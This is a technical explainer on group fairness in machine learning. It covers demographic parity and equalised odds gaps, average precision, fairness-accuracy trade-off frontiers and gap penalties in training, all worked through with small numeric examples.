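# Demographic parity and equalised odds gaps as training targets: the trade-off with accuracy and how it is measured

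## The two gaps, average precision and the trade-off curve

Group fairness research studies differences in how a machine learning model treats demographic groups, such as men and women. Developers can try to shrink such a difference by adding a penalty for it to the training loss. Most work of this kind targets either the demographic parity gap, which compares how often members of each group receive a positive decision, or the equalised odds gap, which compares how often the model errs on each group. Shrinking either gap often makes the predictions worse, so researchers plot accuracy against the gap and rank training methods by the resulting curves.

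### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative, such as toxic and harmless comments. Most classifiers first give each case a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cases that look more likely to be positive. The user then picks a threshold, and every case that scores at or above it counts as positive. A lower threshold raises the true positive rate, which is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive. It also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier marks positive.

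Eight people are enough to illustrate all the measures that follow. Four belong to group A and four to group B, and a model has given them these scores:

| Group | Scores where the true label is positive | Scores where the true label is negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| B | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Here it is one half in both groups, but in real data the base rates often differ. In *Fair Mixup*, Chuang and Mroueh (2021) tested a training method on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. They chose three labels (attractive, smiling, wavy hair) because each had more positive examples in one sex than in the other.

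With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts three people from group A and one from group B. It wrongly accepts the person in A who scored 0.6 and wrongly rejects the person in B who scored 0.4, so its accuracy is six out of eight, or 0.75.

### What the two criteria ask for

In lending and hiring, a gap means that one group gets fewer loans or interviews. Workday, a maker of human resources software, must face a lawsuit over claims that its AI tools weeded out job applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In content moderation, a positive decision is the harmful one because it marks a comment as toxic. Chuang and Mroueh also used a public set of online comments from Jigsaw. They compared comments that mention Black people with those that mention Asian people, the two identities furthest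 apart in how often comments mentioning them are labelled toxic. A filter that learns to treat a mention of one group as a sign of toxicity will flag harmless comments about that group more often than harmless comments about the other.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, meaning that the classifier marks the same share of each group positive, whatever the true labels are. Equivalently, the decision must be statistically independent of the group. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires independence only among people with the same true label, so true positive rates and false positive rates must both be equal across groups. The same paper defines a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay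 have the same chance of a loan in either group, with no condition on those who would default.

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few examples from one group. Second, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ, whereas equalised odds always permits one.

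The second objection holds only if the labels are trustworthy. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of an open-source library for measuring group differences, gives an example where they are not. Recorded crime may be higher in one district because police patrol it more heavily, and a model that predicts those records perfectly reproduces the difference in policing. Demographic parity suits situations like this one, where the data misrepresent the world or accurately describe an unjust state of affairs. Equalised odds is much less meaningful if the label is not a sound measure of what matters. Neither criterion is right in general, and a model can have a small gap on one and a large gap on the other.

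A little arithmetic connects them. A group's selection rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share times its false positive rate. Suppose that a classifier meets equalised odds exactly, so that both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR). Then

demographic parity gap = |base rate of A − base rate of B| × |TPR − FPR|.

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the demographic parity gap is 0.12. The gap is zero if the base rates are equal, or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the decision carries no information about the label. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that when base rates differ, no classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds is more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

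### Formulas and conventions

The criteria are all-or-nothing conditions, and a gap measures how far a classifier is from meeting one. Write SR for a group's selection rate. The thresholded demographic parity gap is

|SR_A − SR_B|,

which for the eight people at threshold 0.5 is |0.75 − 0.25| = 0.50. The score version skips the threshold and compares the mean scores of the two groups. Group A averages 0.65 and group B 0.35, so this gap is 0.30. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, set the two formulas side by side and prove a link between them: the score version is never larger than the thresholded version averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the example that average is also 0.30, because group A's selection rate is at least as high as group B's at every threshold. The two versions can still disagree at any particular threshold, since groups with equal mean scores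 may have different shares of people above it.

Equalised odds involves two differences, one in TPR and one in FPR, and authors combine them in different ways. At threshold 0.5 the classifier accepts both of the truly positive people in group A and one of the two in group B, so the TPRs are 1.0 and 0.5. It accepts one of the two truly negative people in A and neither in B, so the FPRs are 0.5 and 0. Both differences are 0.50. The two main conventions are

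- the larger of the two: max(|TPR_A − TPR_B|, |FPR_A − FPR_B|) = 0.50;
- the sum: |TPR_A − TPR_B| + |FPR_A − FPR_B| = 1.00.

Fairlearn's function for the equalised odds gap returns the larger of the two differences by default and their mean as an option. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, use the sum. They write it with false negative rates in place of true positive rates, and Chai and colleagues write it with true negative rates in place of false positive rates. Neither substitution changes the result, because each pair of rates adds up to one. Using the sum instead of the larger difference can as much as double the result. A gap of 0.10 measured as the larger difference can be anything from 0.10 to 0.20 measured as the sum, so two papers' figures are comparable only if both state which they used.

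The score version of the equalised odds gap replaces each rate with a mean score. Among the truly positive, group A averages 0.85 and group B 0.55; among the truly negative, the averages are 0.45 and 0.15. Each difference is 0.30, and Chuang and Mroueh add the two to get 0.60. They also use this version in the training loss, where a penalty has to respond smoothly to small changes in the scores.

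| Gap | Thresholded at 0.5 | Score version |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Equalised odds, larger of two | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Equalised odds, sum | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Taking absolute values matters because signed differences can cancel out. If group A's TPR is 0.2 higher than group B's and its FPR is 0.2 lower, the signed average is zero, although the classifier performs better for group A on both measures. In a GitHub code review, one participant expressed surprise that AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, allowed this cancellation.

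Some authors report the ratio of selection rates instead of the difference. In the example, the ratio is 0.25 to 0.75, or about 0.33, far below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule". That rule comes from US federal employment law, where a breach is only preliminary evidence of discrimination. Fairlearn's documentation warns against using it as a general test of fairness.

### Average precision

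Accuracy depends on the threshold, and when one class is rare, a classifier can score high accuracy by always predicting the common one. Many papers that plot trade-offs therefore use average precision (AP), which depends only on how the scores rank the cases. With the cases sorted from highest score to lowest, AP is the mean of the precision values at each truly positive case. The precision at a case is the share of true positives among that case and all those ranked above it.

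Sorted this way, the eight people have the labels positive, positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative, negative. Precision is 1 at each of the first three positives. The fourth positive is fifth in the list, behind one negative, so precision there is 4/5. AP is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95. The list includes both groups, so AP measures how well the model ranks everyone together.

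The standard software formula, in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, looks different but gives the same number. It adds up the precision at each threshold, from high to low, weighted by the increase in recall (the true positive rate) since the previous threshold. According to the documentation, AP differs from the area under the precision-recall curve computed with straight lines between the points, which can be too optimistic.

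AP values from different data sets are hard to compare because a model that ranks cases at random has an AP close to the share of positives. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness training methods, includes an unconstrained model, which is trained for prediction alone. Its AP was 0.996 on KDDCensus, a census data set where about 94% of cases are positive. On Adult, a smaller census data set where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and about a quarter do, its AP was 0.785.

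### Reading a trade-off plot

A trade-off plot has accuracy or AP on one axis and a gap on the other. Each trained model is one point, and training repeatedly with different penalty strengths produces a curve for each method. The curve starts near the unconstrained model. On Adult, with sex as the group, Han and colleagues report that this model has an AP of 0.785, a demographic parity gap of 0.167 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.079, averaged over ten runs. Some data sets have almost no gap to reduce. On a US census task of predicting employment, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.006 before any intervention, and the benchmark paper advises against using that pairing of task and group to assess fairness methods.

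As the penalty grows, the points usually move towards smaller gaps and lower AP. With a large enough penalty, a model can reach a gap of zero by giving everyone the same score, but such a model is useless. On Adult, however, Chuang and Mroueh's method reduced the equalised odds gap and reached a higher AP than the unconstrained model.

Which corner of a trade-off plot is best depends on how the axes are drawn. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) plots accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, so the best results are at the bottom right. Chai and colleagues draw their plots so that the best results are at the upper right.

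Comparing points needs a rule, because a model with higher accuracy and a larger gap is neither better nor worse without a view on how much the gap matters. The rule is dominance. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, state it formally: one classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate and has at least as small a gap, and is strictly better on one of the two. The eight people show it at work. Keep the scores as they are and move the one threshold that applies to everybody:

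| Threshold | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.65 dominates the threshold of 0.5 used so far, because it gives higher accuracy and half the gap. The thresholds 0.35 and 0.65 tie. The threshold of 0.95 rejects everyone and is right only half the time, but no other row in the table dominates it, because none has a gap of zero. AP stays at 0.95 in every row, since moving the threshold does not change how people are ranked.

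One method beats another outright if, for every point on the second method's trade-off curve, the first method's curve has a point that dominates it. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how large a gap the user will accept.

### A method's curve and the frontier

A curve records what one method achieved. The frontier is the best accuracy that any model in a stated class can reach at each size of gap. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it from the other side, as the smallest gap available at each level of accuracy. For a class of models H and a required accuracy ψ,

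frontier(ψ) = the minimum of gap(h) over all models h in H with accuracy(h) ≥ ψ.

Both quantities refer to the full population from which the data come, so nobody can read the frontier off a test set exactly.

The frontier depends heavily on the stated class of classifiers. Among rules that apply one threshold to all eight people, the best points are an accuracy of 0.875 with a gap of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.5 with no gap. With separate thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B, the classifier gets all eight people right and selects half of each group, for an accuracy of 1.0 and a gap of zero. This point dominates every row of the table. The example is unusually favourable because the base rates are equal and, within each group, every positive outscores every negative. Sakata and Fukuchi take the widest class possible, all functions of a person's features and group. Taufiq and colleagues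 fix a class such as neural networks of a given design. Chai and colleagues call the frontier for a narrower class like this model-specific and the frontier for the wider class model-agnostic. A method can lie close to the model-specific frontier but far from the model-agnostic one.

Measured curves also differ from the best trade-off curve their model class can achieve. Taufiq and colleagues name two causes: training and test sets are finite, and training minimises smooth substitutes for the gap and the error rate. The second can produce odd results. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports that one competing penalty, meant to reduce the demographic parity gap, left it above 14.0 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.22 for the plain network. Such a result is evidence about the optimisation, not about how much accuracy a model must lose to be fair on those data.

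Papers do not always distinguish the curve from the frontier. The "Pareto frontier" in *FairPOT* (2025) is the set of tested points left after removing the dominated ones, so it is still a curve in the sense used here. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that such a set can fall well short of the actual frontier. It tried 100 × 100 pairs of group thresholds on a test set of 40,222 cases and kept the non-dominated pairs. These clearly dominated the "Pareto frontier" that an earlier training-time method had produced.

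Estimates of the true frontier can also be wrong. Chai and colleagues criticise earlier work that approximated it by taking a trained model and randomly flipping some of its decisions until the groups matched. Random flipping loses more accuracy than necessary, so the estimated frontier is too low and other methods can exceed it. Chai and colleagues instead compute an upper bound. Once the base rates and group sizes are known, accuracy and both gaps depend only on the true positive and true negative rates of each group. They search over these four rates for the highest accuracy at each permitted gap, using the accuracy of ordinary training as a ceiling, both overall and within each group. The bound is quick to compute, but it relies on the assumption that a fairness intervention never improves on ordinary training. Chuang and Mroueh recorded a higher AP on Adult with their penalty than without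 it, which is a reason for some caution about that assumption.

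## What theory says about the best achievable trade-off

Anyone who knew the full distribution of features, groups and labels could directly calculate the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and the fairness gap. Nobody knows this distribution for real data, but the calculation separates the loss of accuracy that a criterion makes unavoidable from any further loss due to the training method. When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity reduces accuracy even if prediction is perfect. Any accuracy lost to equalised odds is due entirely to imperfect prediction.

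### Demographic parity and unequal base rates

Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that 60% of A and 30% of B are truly positive. A perfect predictor selects exactly those people, so its demographic parity gap is 0.30. Closing the gap means changing some correct decisions to wrong ones. A classifier that selects 45% of each group must wrongly reject 15% of A and wrongly accept 15% of B, for an error rate of 15%. One that selects 60% of each group can avoid all mistakes in A but must wrongly accept 30% of B, so the overall error rate is again 15%.

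Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that nothing can do better. Under exact demographic parity,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|.

A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only through mistakes, so the two differ by at most the group's error rate. If both groups have the same selection rate, the distances from that rate to the two base rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates, and so do the two groups' error rates. This holds for every algorithm and every set of features, whether or not the model uses group membership as an input. It also holds for the score version of the gap, if "error" means the average distance between score and label.

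At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference. For approximate parity, Zhao and Gordon subtract the remaining gap from the right-hand side. With a permitted gap of 0.10, the two error rates in the example must add up to at least 0.20, so their average is at least 10%. A perfect predictor therefore loses half a point of accuracy for every point of gap it removes.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, but overall accuracy weights them by size. If group A made up 90% of the population, the most accurate way to reach parity would be to select 60% of each group. Overall error would be only 3%, all of it in group B, where 30% of decisions would be wrong.

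On real data, error rates can be well above the bound. In the Adult income data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are labelled positive, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.197. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on these data together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features. They then raised the weight on defeating the adversary.

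| Weight on the adversary | Demographic parity gap | Sum of group error rates | Lower bound on that sum | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 | 15.7% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 20.1% |

The plain network already made more mistakes than exact parity requires, and removing five-sixths of its gap lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In the last row, raising the weight from 5 to 50 reduced the gap by another 0.004 but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Changing the decisions for 0.4% of the women would have reduced the gap by the same amount and lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points, because women are about a third of the data. Most of the 3.5-point loss therefore came from the training rather than from any limit in the data.

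### Equalised odds and imperfect prediction

Equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor, so it has no floor like the one for demographic parity.

Equalised odds lowers accuracy when one group is harder to predict than the other. Suppose both groups have a base rate of one half. The best available rule for group A has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, while the best rule for group B has rates of 0.7 and 0.3. Error is 10% in A and 30% in B, or 20% on average. No rule for group B can match group A's rates, so equalised odds forces the classifier to be as inaccurate for A as it is for B. This raises the average error to 30% without reducing the error in group B.

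Better information about group B would remove the loss of accuracy, since the classifier could then raise B's rates to A's level. But the base-rate floor under demographic parity falls only if the groups' base rates move closer together, however good the information is.

### The optimal classifier sets a threshold for each group

Real predictors fall between these extremes, and their frontier depends on how the true probabilities are spread within each group. Let p be the probability that a person is truly positive, given their features and group. Accepting that person is correct with probability p and rejecting them with probability 1 − p, so accepting rather than rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. Without a fairness criterion, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with p above one half.

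Now add a penalty of λ times the demographic parity gap to the error rate, and let A be the group with the higher selection rate. Accepting one more member of A widens the gap, and it does so by more if A is small, because each member then makes up a larger share of the group. With q for a group's share of the population, a member of A is worth accepting only if 2p − 1 exceeds λ/q_A. Accepting a member of B narrows the gap, so 2p − 1 may fall as low as −λ/q_B. The thresholds on p are therefore

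- group A: 1/2 + λ/(2q_A);
- group B: 1/2 − λ/(2q_B).

Equal opportunity counts only people who are truly positive, so a person's effect on the gap is proportional to p. Let r be the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and is truly positive, and let A be the group with the higher true positive rate. The thresholds become

- group A: 1/(2 − λ/r_A);
- group B: 1/(2 + λ/r_B).

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that for any permitted gap, some value of λ makes a rule of this form at least as accurate as any other classifier within that gap. Their proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test at a given false alarm rate. Equalised odds needs two values of λ, one for each error rate, but the optimal rule still uses one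 threshold per group.

The smaller group's threshold moves further. With shares of 80% and 20% and λ = 0.08, the larger group's threshold shifts by 0.05 and the smaller group's by 0.20. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, had already derived the demographic parity thresholds and explained that small shifts preserve accuracy, which matters most in the larger group. One corollary in the 2024 paper omits the 2 that divides λ, but the 2022 paper and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) both include it.

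The result depends on three assumptions. First, the classifier uses each person's true probability, which a trained model only estimates. Second, the probabilities vary continuously, so almost nobody sits exactly on a threshold; otherwise the optimal rule has to decide some borderline cases at random. Sakata and Fukuchi make the same continuity assumption for their method, which applies the thresholds on a log-odds scale. Third, the classifier can use a person's group when it makes a decision.

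The law may forbid a classifier from using group membership. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and that the common reading of the act rules out separate models for separate groups. Zeng and colleagues also derive the optimal rule for classifiers that can't use group membership. Each person's threshold then depends on how strongly their other features suggest that they belong to one group or the other. Someone whose features are typical of group A faces a higher threshold than someone whose features are typical of group B. Because the rule relies on an imperfect guess about group membership, this frontier can be no better than the one for classifiers that use group membership directly, and it is usually worse.

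### A worked example

Suppose two groups are the same size. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. The base rates are the averages, 0.6 and 0.4.

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the classifier selects 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, a gap of 0.25. Its error rate is 28.75%, and no classifier can do better, because most people's outcomes are genuinely uncertain. Each group's share is one half, so the formula gives thresholds of 0.5 + λ for A and 0.5 − λ for B. Moving a threshold by λ changes the decision for a fraction λ/0.8 = 1.25λ of the group, and the two changes together reduce the gap to

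gap = 0.25 − 2.5λ.

The people affected first are close to toss-ups. Reversing the decision for someone with a probability of 0.5 + u adds only 2u to the expected number of mistakes. Averaged over everyone between the old threshold and the new one, this gives

extra error = 1.25λ².

Exact parity requires a penalty of λ = 0.1, which lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. A penalty of 0.05 halves the gap and lowers accuracy by 0.31 points, a quarter as much. Raising λ above 0.1 has no further effect because the gap is already zero.

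| Requirement | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap (larger of two) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.172 | 28.75% |
| Half the parity gap | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.125 | 0.043 | 29.06% |
| Exact equal opportunity | 0.562 | 0.429 | 0.084 | 0.002 | 29.31% |
| Exact equalised odds | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0 | 29.31% |
| Parity gap of 0.05 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 29.55% |
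| Exact demographic parity | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.083 | 30.00% |

Reducing one gap also reduces the other at first. Beyond thresholds of 0.567 and 0.433, reducing the demographic parity gap reopens the equalised odds gap in the other direction. At exact demographic parity, the true positive rate is 0.67 in group A and 0.75 in group B.

For the same two groups, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the base-rate bound implies an average error of at least 10% under exact parity. A perfect predictor would lose 10 points of accuracy. The best achievable predictor here loses only 1.25 points, because it already makes so many mistakes that parity adds few new ones. The difference in base rates alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a penalty will reduce accuracy.

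The pattern of growing accuracy loss is general. Zeng and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further reduction of the same size raises the error by at least as much as the one before. This is because a coin toss between two classifiers achieves the average of their errors and the average of their gaps, so the frontier is never worse than the straight line between two points on it. The frontier is straight for a perfect predictor and curves when many people have probabilities near one half. The theorem applies only to the frontier, and the curve of an actual training method can have any shape.

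### Both criteria at once

The formula linking demographic parity and equalised odds implies that, when base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies both exactly must have equal true and false positive rates. If s is that common rate and b is the base rate of the whole population, accuracy is bs + (1 − b)(1 − s). This is highest when s is 0 or 1, so the best such classifier gives everyone the same answer. In the worked example its error is 50%, so satisfying both criteria exactly lowers accuracy by 21.25 points, while satisfying either one alone lowers it by at most 1.25 points.

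Near misses are far cheaper. The same arithmetic, with small gaps allowed, gives for each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (demographic parity gap + equalised odds gap) / |difference in base rates|,

where the equalised odds gap is the larger of its two parts. The thresholds 0.58 and 0.42 show how much room this leaves. They hold the demographic parity gap to 0.05 and the equalised odds gap to 0.033, and they cost only 0.8 points of accuracy. Chai and colleagues advise evaluators not to expect small violations of both criteria. That advice fits data with very different base rates better than data like these. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.2, a classifier with the same difference between its true and false positive rates would need gaps that add up to at least 0.21, compared with 0.083 here.

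### Estimating the frontier from soft labels

Using these formulas on real data requires the true probabilities. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they are available as soft labels, which give each case a probability of being positive instead of a yes or no. The method needs only each case's soft label and group, so it doesn't use the features or train a classifier.

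The procedure splits the cases into two halves. It uses the first to calculate the group shares, which are needed to convert a chosen λ into a threshold for each group, and the second to calculate the error and the gap at those thresholds. A case with soft label c adds an expected error of 1 − c if it is above its group's threshold and c if it is below. For demographic parity, the gap is the difference between the groups' shares of cases above their thresholds. For equal opportunity, the cases in those shares are weighted by c. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the frontier. Sharma and colleagues do not cover equalised odds.

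They prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of cases grows, under these conditions:

- the soft labels are the exact probabilities, without noise;
- within each group, the probabilities vary continuously and do not bunch too tightly around any value;
- the group of every case is known;
- λ is chosen before looking at the data.

Sharma and colleagues' own algorithm breaks the last condition because it picks each new λ based on the gap it has just estimated. They acknowledge this and note that a fixed grid of values would restore the guarantee.

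The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Under its sufficient condition, estimating the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 860,000 soft labels in the second half alone, while the Adult dataset has about 45,000 cases in total. The condition is conservative, and smaller samples will often be enough. But in the worked example parity raised the error rate by only 1.25 points, so an uncertainty of one point would matter.

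Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. The first was synthetic, with normally distributed features, so they could calculate the probabilities exactly. For the second, CIFAR-10H, they averaged many people's labels for each image. For the third, Adult, they used the predictions of a logistic regression model. They compared their frontier with the curves of four existing methods, averaged over five runs. At each gap, their estimated error was lower than that of three of the methods, and it varied least between runs.

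The exception was MIFPO, which calculates a demographic parity trade-off from the same soft labels. Its error was even lower in almost all cases. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which may be lower than any classifier can reach. This is plausible, and the known probabilities in the synthetic data support it. On the Adult dataset, the two estimates differ and the true frontier is unknown, so the experiment cannot show which estimate is closer.

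The synthetic test is the most convincing of the three because it meets the method's assumptions. Averaged human labels can take only certain values and are noisy. The Adult result depends on the logistic regression. If its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, the method will underestimate the achievable error and make every real classifier look further from the frontier than it is.

Several of the competing methods had errors well above the unconstrained optimum even when the permitted gap was too large to restrict them. Sharma and colleagues suspect overfitting. Whatever the cause, part of the distance between these methods' published curves and the frontier was ordinary prediction error unrelated to fairness.

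### How close finite data can come

Even a method that aims at exactly the right point on the frontier will miss it, because it learns from a sample. Fallah and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised in October 2026, calculate the size of this miss for a different problem from the one in the rest of this section. In their problem, a single linear model predicts a numerical outcome for both groups, error is measured as mean squared error, and fairness means a small difference between the two groups' errors. The mechanism they describe may well apply to demographic parity and equalised odds gaps too, though their numbers do not.

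In this set-up, a planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error and wants the linear model that minimises the weighted total error in the full population. If the noise in the outcomes is similar in both groups, varying the weight traces the whole frontier. The planner has only a sample, so the fitted model differs slightly from the target.

A fitted model can have almost exactly the intended overall accuracy but a noticeably different gap between groups. The weighted total error is at its minimum at the target, so a small miss barely changes it, and the expected excess over that minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. Each group's own error is generally not at its minimum there, and it typically shifts by an amount proportional to 1/√n. With 10,000 cases per group, and ignoring constants, the total changes by 0.0001 and a single group's error by 0.01.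 Fallah and colleagues prove for a simple case that, in large samples, a given group ends up better off than the planner intended about half the time, while the other group loses.

How the planner should collect data depends on whether it already knows how the features vary within each group. A lender knows this if, for example, it has the features of every applicant but repayment records for only a few. Its remaining loss comes from noise in the outcomes, so it should collect more repayment records from the group that it gives more weight, or that has noisier outcomes or more widely spread features. If the lender must also learn how the features vary, it incurs a second loss that grows with the square of the difference between the two groups' coefficients. When that difference is large, the best plan moves towards equal numbers from each group, even if the lender gives one group more weight.

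The last of their results covers the whole frontier at once, which matters to anyone who fits many models and picks one afterwards. With high probability, the distance between the intended and the actual pair of group errors is, for every choice of weight, at most a constant times the sum over the two groups of

√((d + log(8/δ))/n) + (d + log(8/δ))/n,

where d is the number of features, n is the group's sample size and δ is approximately the permitted chance of failure. With 100 features and δ = 0.05, a group of 1,000 contributes nearly four times as much to the bound as a group of 10,000, so the smaller group largely determines how well the data can pin down the frontier. The constant depends on unknown properties of the population, which means that the formula gives a rate of improvement and not a usable margin of error.

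These results assume that the outcome is a linear function of the features, with separate coefficients for each group, and that extreme feature values are rare. The uniform bound also requires noise that is independent of the features and rarely extreme. The same uneven effect on the two groups also appears in an extension to logistic regression and related models, but only as an approximation for large samples.

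## Training with a gap penalty

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which lowers a loss through many small changes to the model's parameters. To reduce a fairness gap this way, a developer needs a version of the gap that responds to those changes. A gap penalty acts on the scores while the model is still learning them, whereas the optimal rules in the previous section set thresholds on known probabilities.

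### From a gap to a gradient

A selection rate is the share of people whose scores reach the threshold. A small change to the parameters shifts every score slightly but usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. Jain, Huber and Elmasri (2021), in *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, give the example of a score that rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when the threshold is 0.5, which leaves the decision positive.

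The usual remedy is to penalise the score version of the gap:

loss = average cross-entropy + λ × |mean score of A − mean score of B|.

The prediction loss is cross-entropy, which for each person is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) still uses the simple gap penalty, applying it to the predicted probability that parts of an image belong to the foreground.

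Suppose that n people are in the calculation, n_A from group A and n_B from group B, and that A has the higher mean score. Raising one A member's score by a small amount raises A's mean by 1/n_A of that amount. The gradient of the penalty with respect to a person's score is therefore

- +λ/n_A for each member of A;
- −λ/n_B for each member of B.

Gradient descent lowers the scores in A and raises those in B. The total push on each group is λ, divided among its members, so with 900 people in A and 100 in B, each member of B receives a push nine times as large as each member of A does.

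A network normally produces log-odds z, which the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a score s. A small change in z changes s by s(1 − s) times as much. With y equal to 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, the full gradient with respect to z is

- (s − y)/n + λs(1 − s)/n_A for a member of A;
- (s − y)/n − λs(1 − s)/n_B for a member of B.

Four of the eight people from the earlier example show how the two terms balance. Here λ is 1, and a plus sign means the step raises the person's log-odds.

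| Group | Score | True label | Push from cross-entropy | Push from the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Positive | +0.0125 | −0.0225 | −0.0100 |
| A | 0.6 | Negative | −0.0750 | −0.0600 | −0.1350 |
| B | 0.4 | Positive | +0.0750 | +0.0600 | +0.1350 |
| B | 0.2 | Negative | −0.0250 | +0.0400 | +0.0150 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model misclassifies the two middle people, and the penalty pushes their scores in the same direction as their labels do. For the other two people, the penalty outweighs the label and makes a correct score slightly worse.

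These formulas also connect the penalty to the optimal thresholds. Imagine a model flexible enough to choose a separate score for every true probability p in each group. While A's mean is still higher, and with q for a group's share of the population, the two pushes cancel where p = s + (λ/q_A)s(1 − s) in group A and p = s − (λ/q_B)s(1 − s) in group B. A threshold of 0.5 on the scores then amounts to thresholds on p of

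- group A: 1/2 + λ/(4q_A);
- group B: 1/2 − λ/(4q_B).

This has the same form as the optimal rule for demographic parity, except that λ counts half as much. A gap penalty can therefore produce the right kind of classifier in principle, but a real network can't set each score freely and may not have access to group membership.

Some developers square the gap, which multiplies the penalty's gradient by twice the size of the gap, so the gradient shrinks as the gap closes. With the absolute value, the gradient stays the same size however small the gap is, and it reverses abruptly when the other group's mean becomes higher. One baseline in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds up the squared differences in mean log-odds between every pair of groups. With log-odds, the factor s(1 − s) disappears, so the gradient is the same for confident and uncertain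 predictions.

Another option is to approximate the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, as Jain and colleagues do by passing each score through a sigmoid centred on 0.5. As they write it, however, the sigmoid only rises from 0.38 to 0.62 as the score goes from 0 to 1, so it is flatter than the raw score and a worse approximation of the threshold. A steeper sigmoid would be a better approximation, but its gradient would almost vanish for anyone whose score is far from 0.5.

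All these penalties push a whole group's scores in one direction and give little information about which individuals' scores should change. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) make this criticism in *fairret* and propose a method that, at each step, finds the gap-free set of scores closest to the model's current scores and penalises the distance between the two. On four data sets with ten random seeds each, this method reduced demographic parity and equal opportunity violations with a smaller loss of ranking quality than penalising the violation directly.

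### Small batches

Training works through the data in batches, and the penalty compares only the people in the current batch. If group B makes up 5% of the data, about one in five random batches of 32 contains nobody from B. Those batches have no mean score for B, so the program has to skip the penalty for that step. If a batch contains one member of B, the penalty's entire adjustment for the group applies to that person's score, whatever their label.

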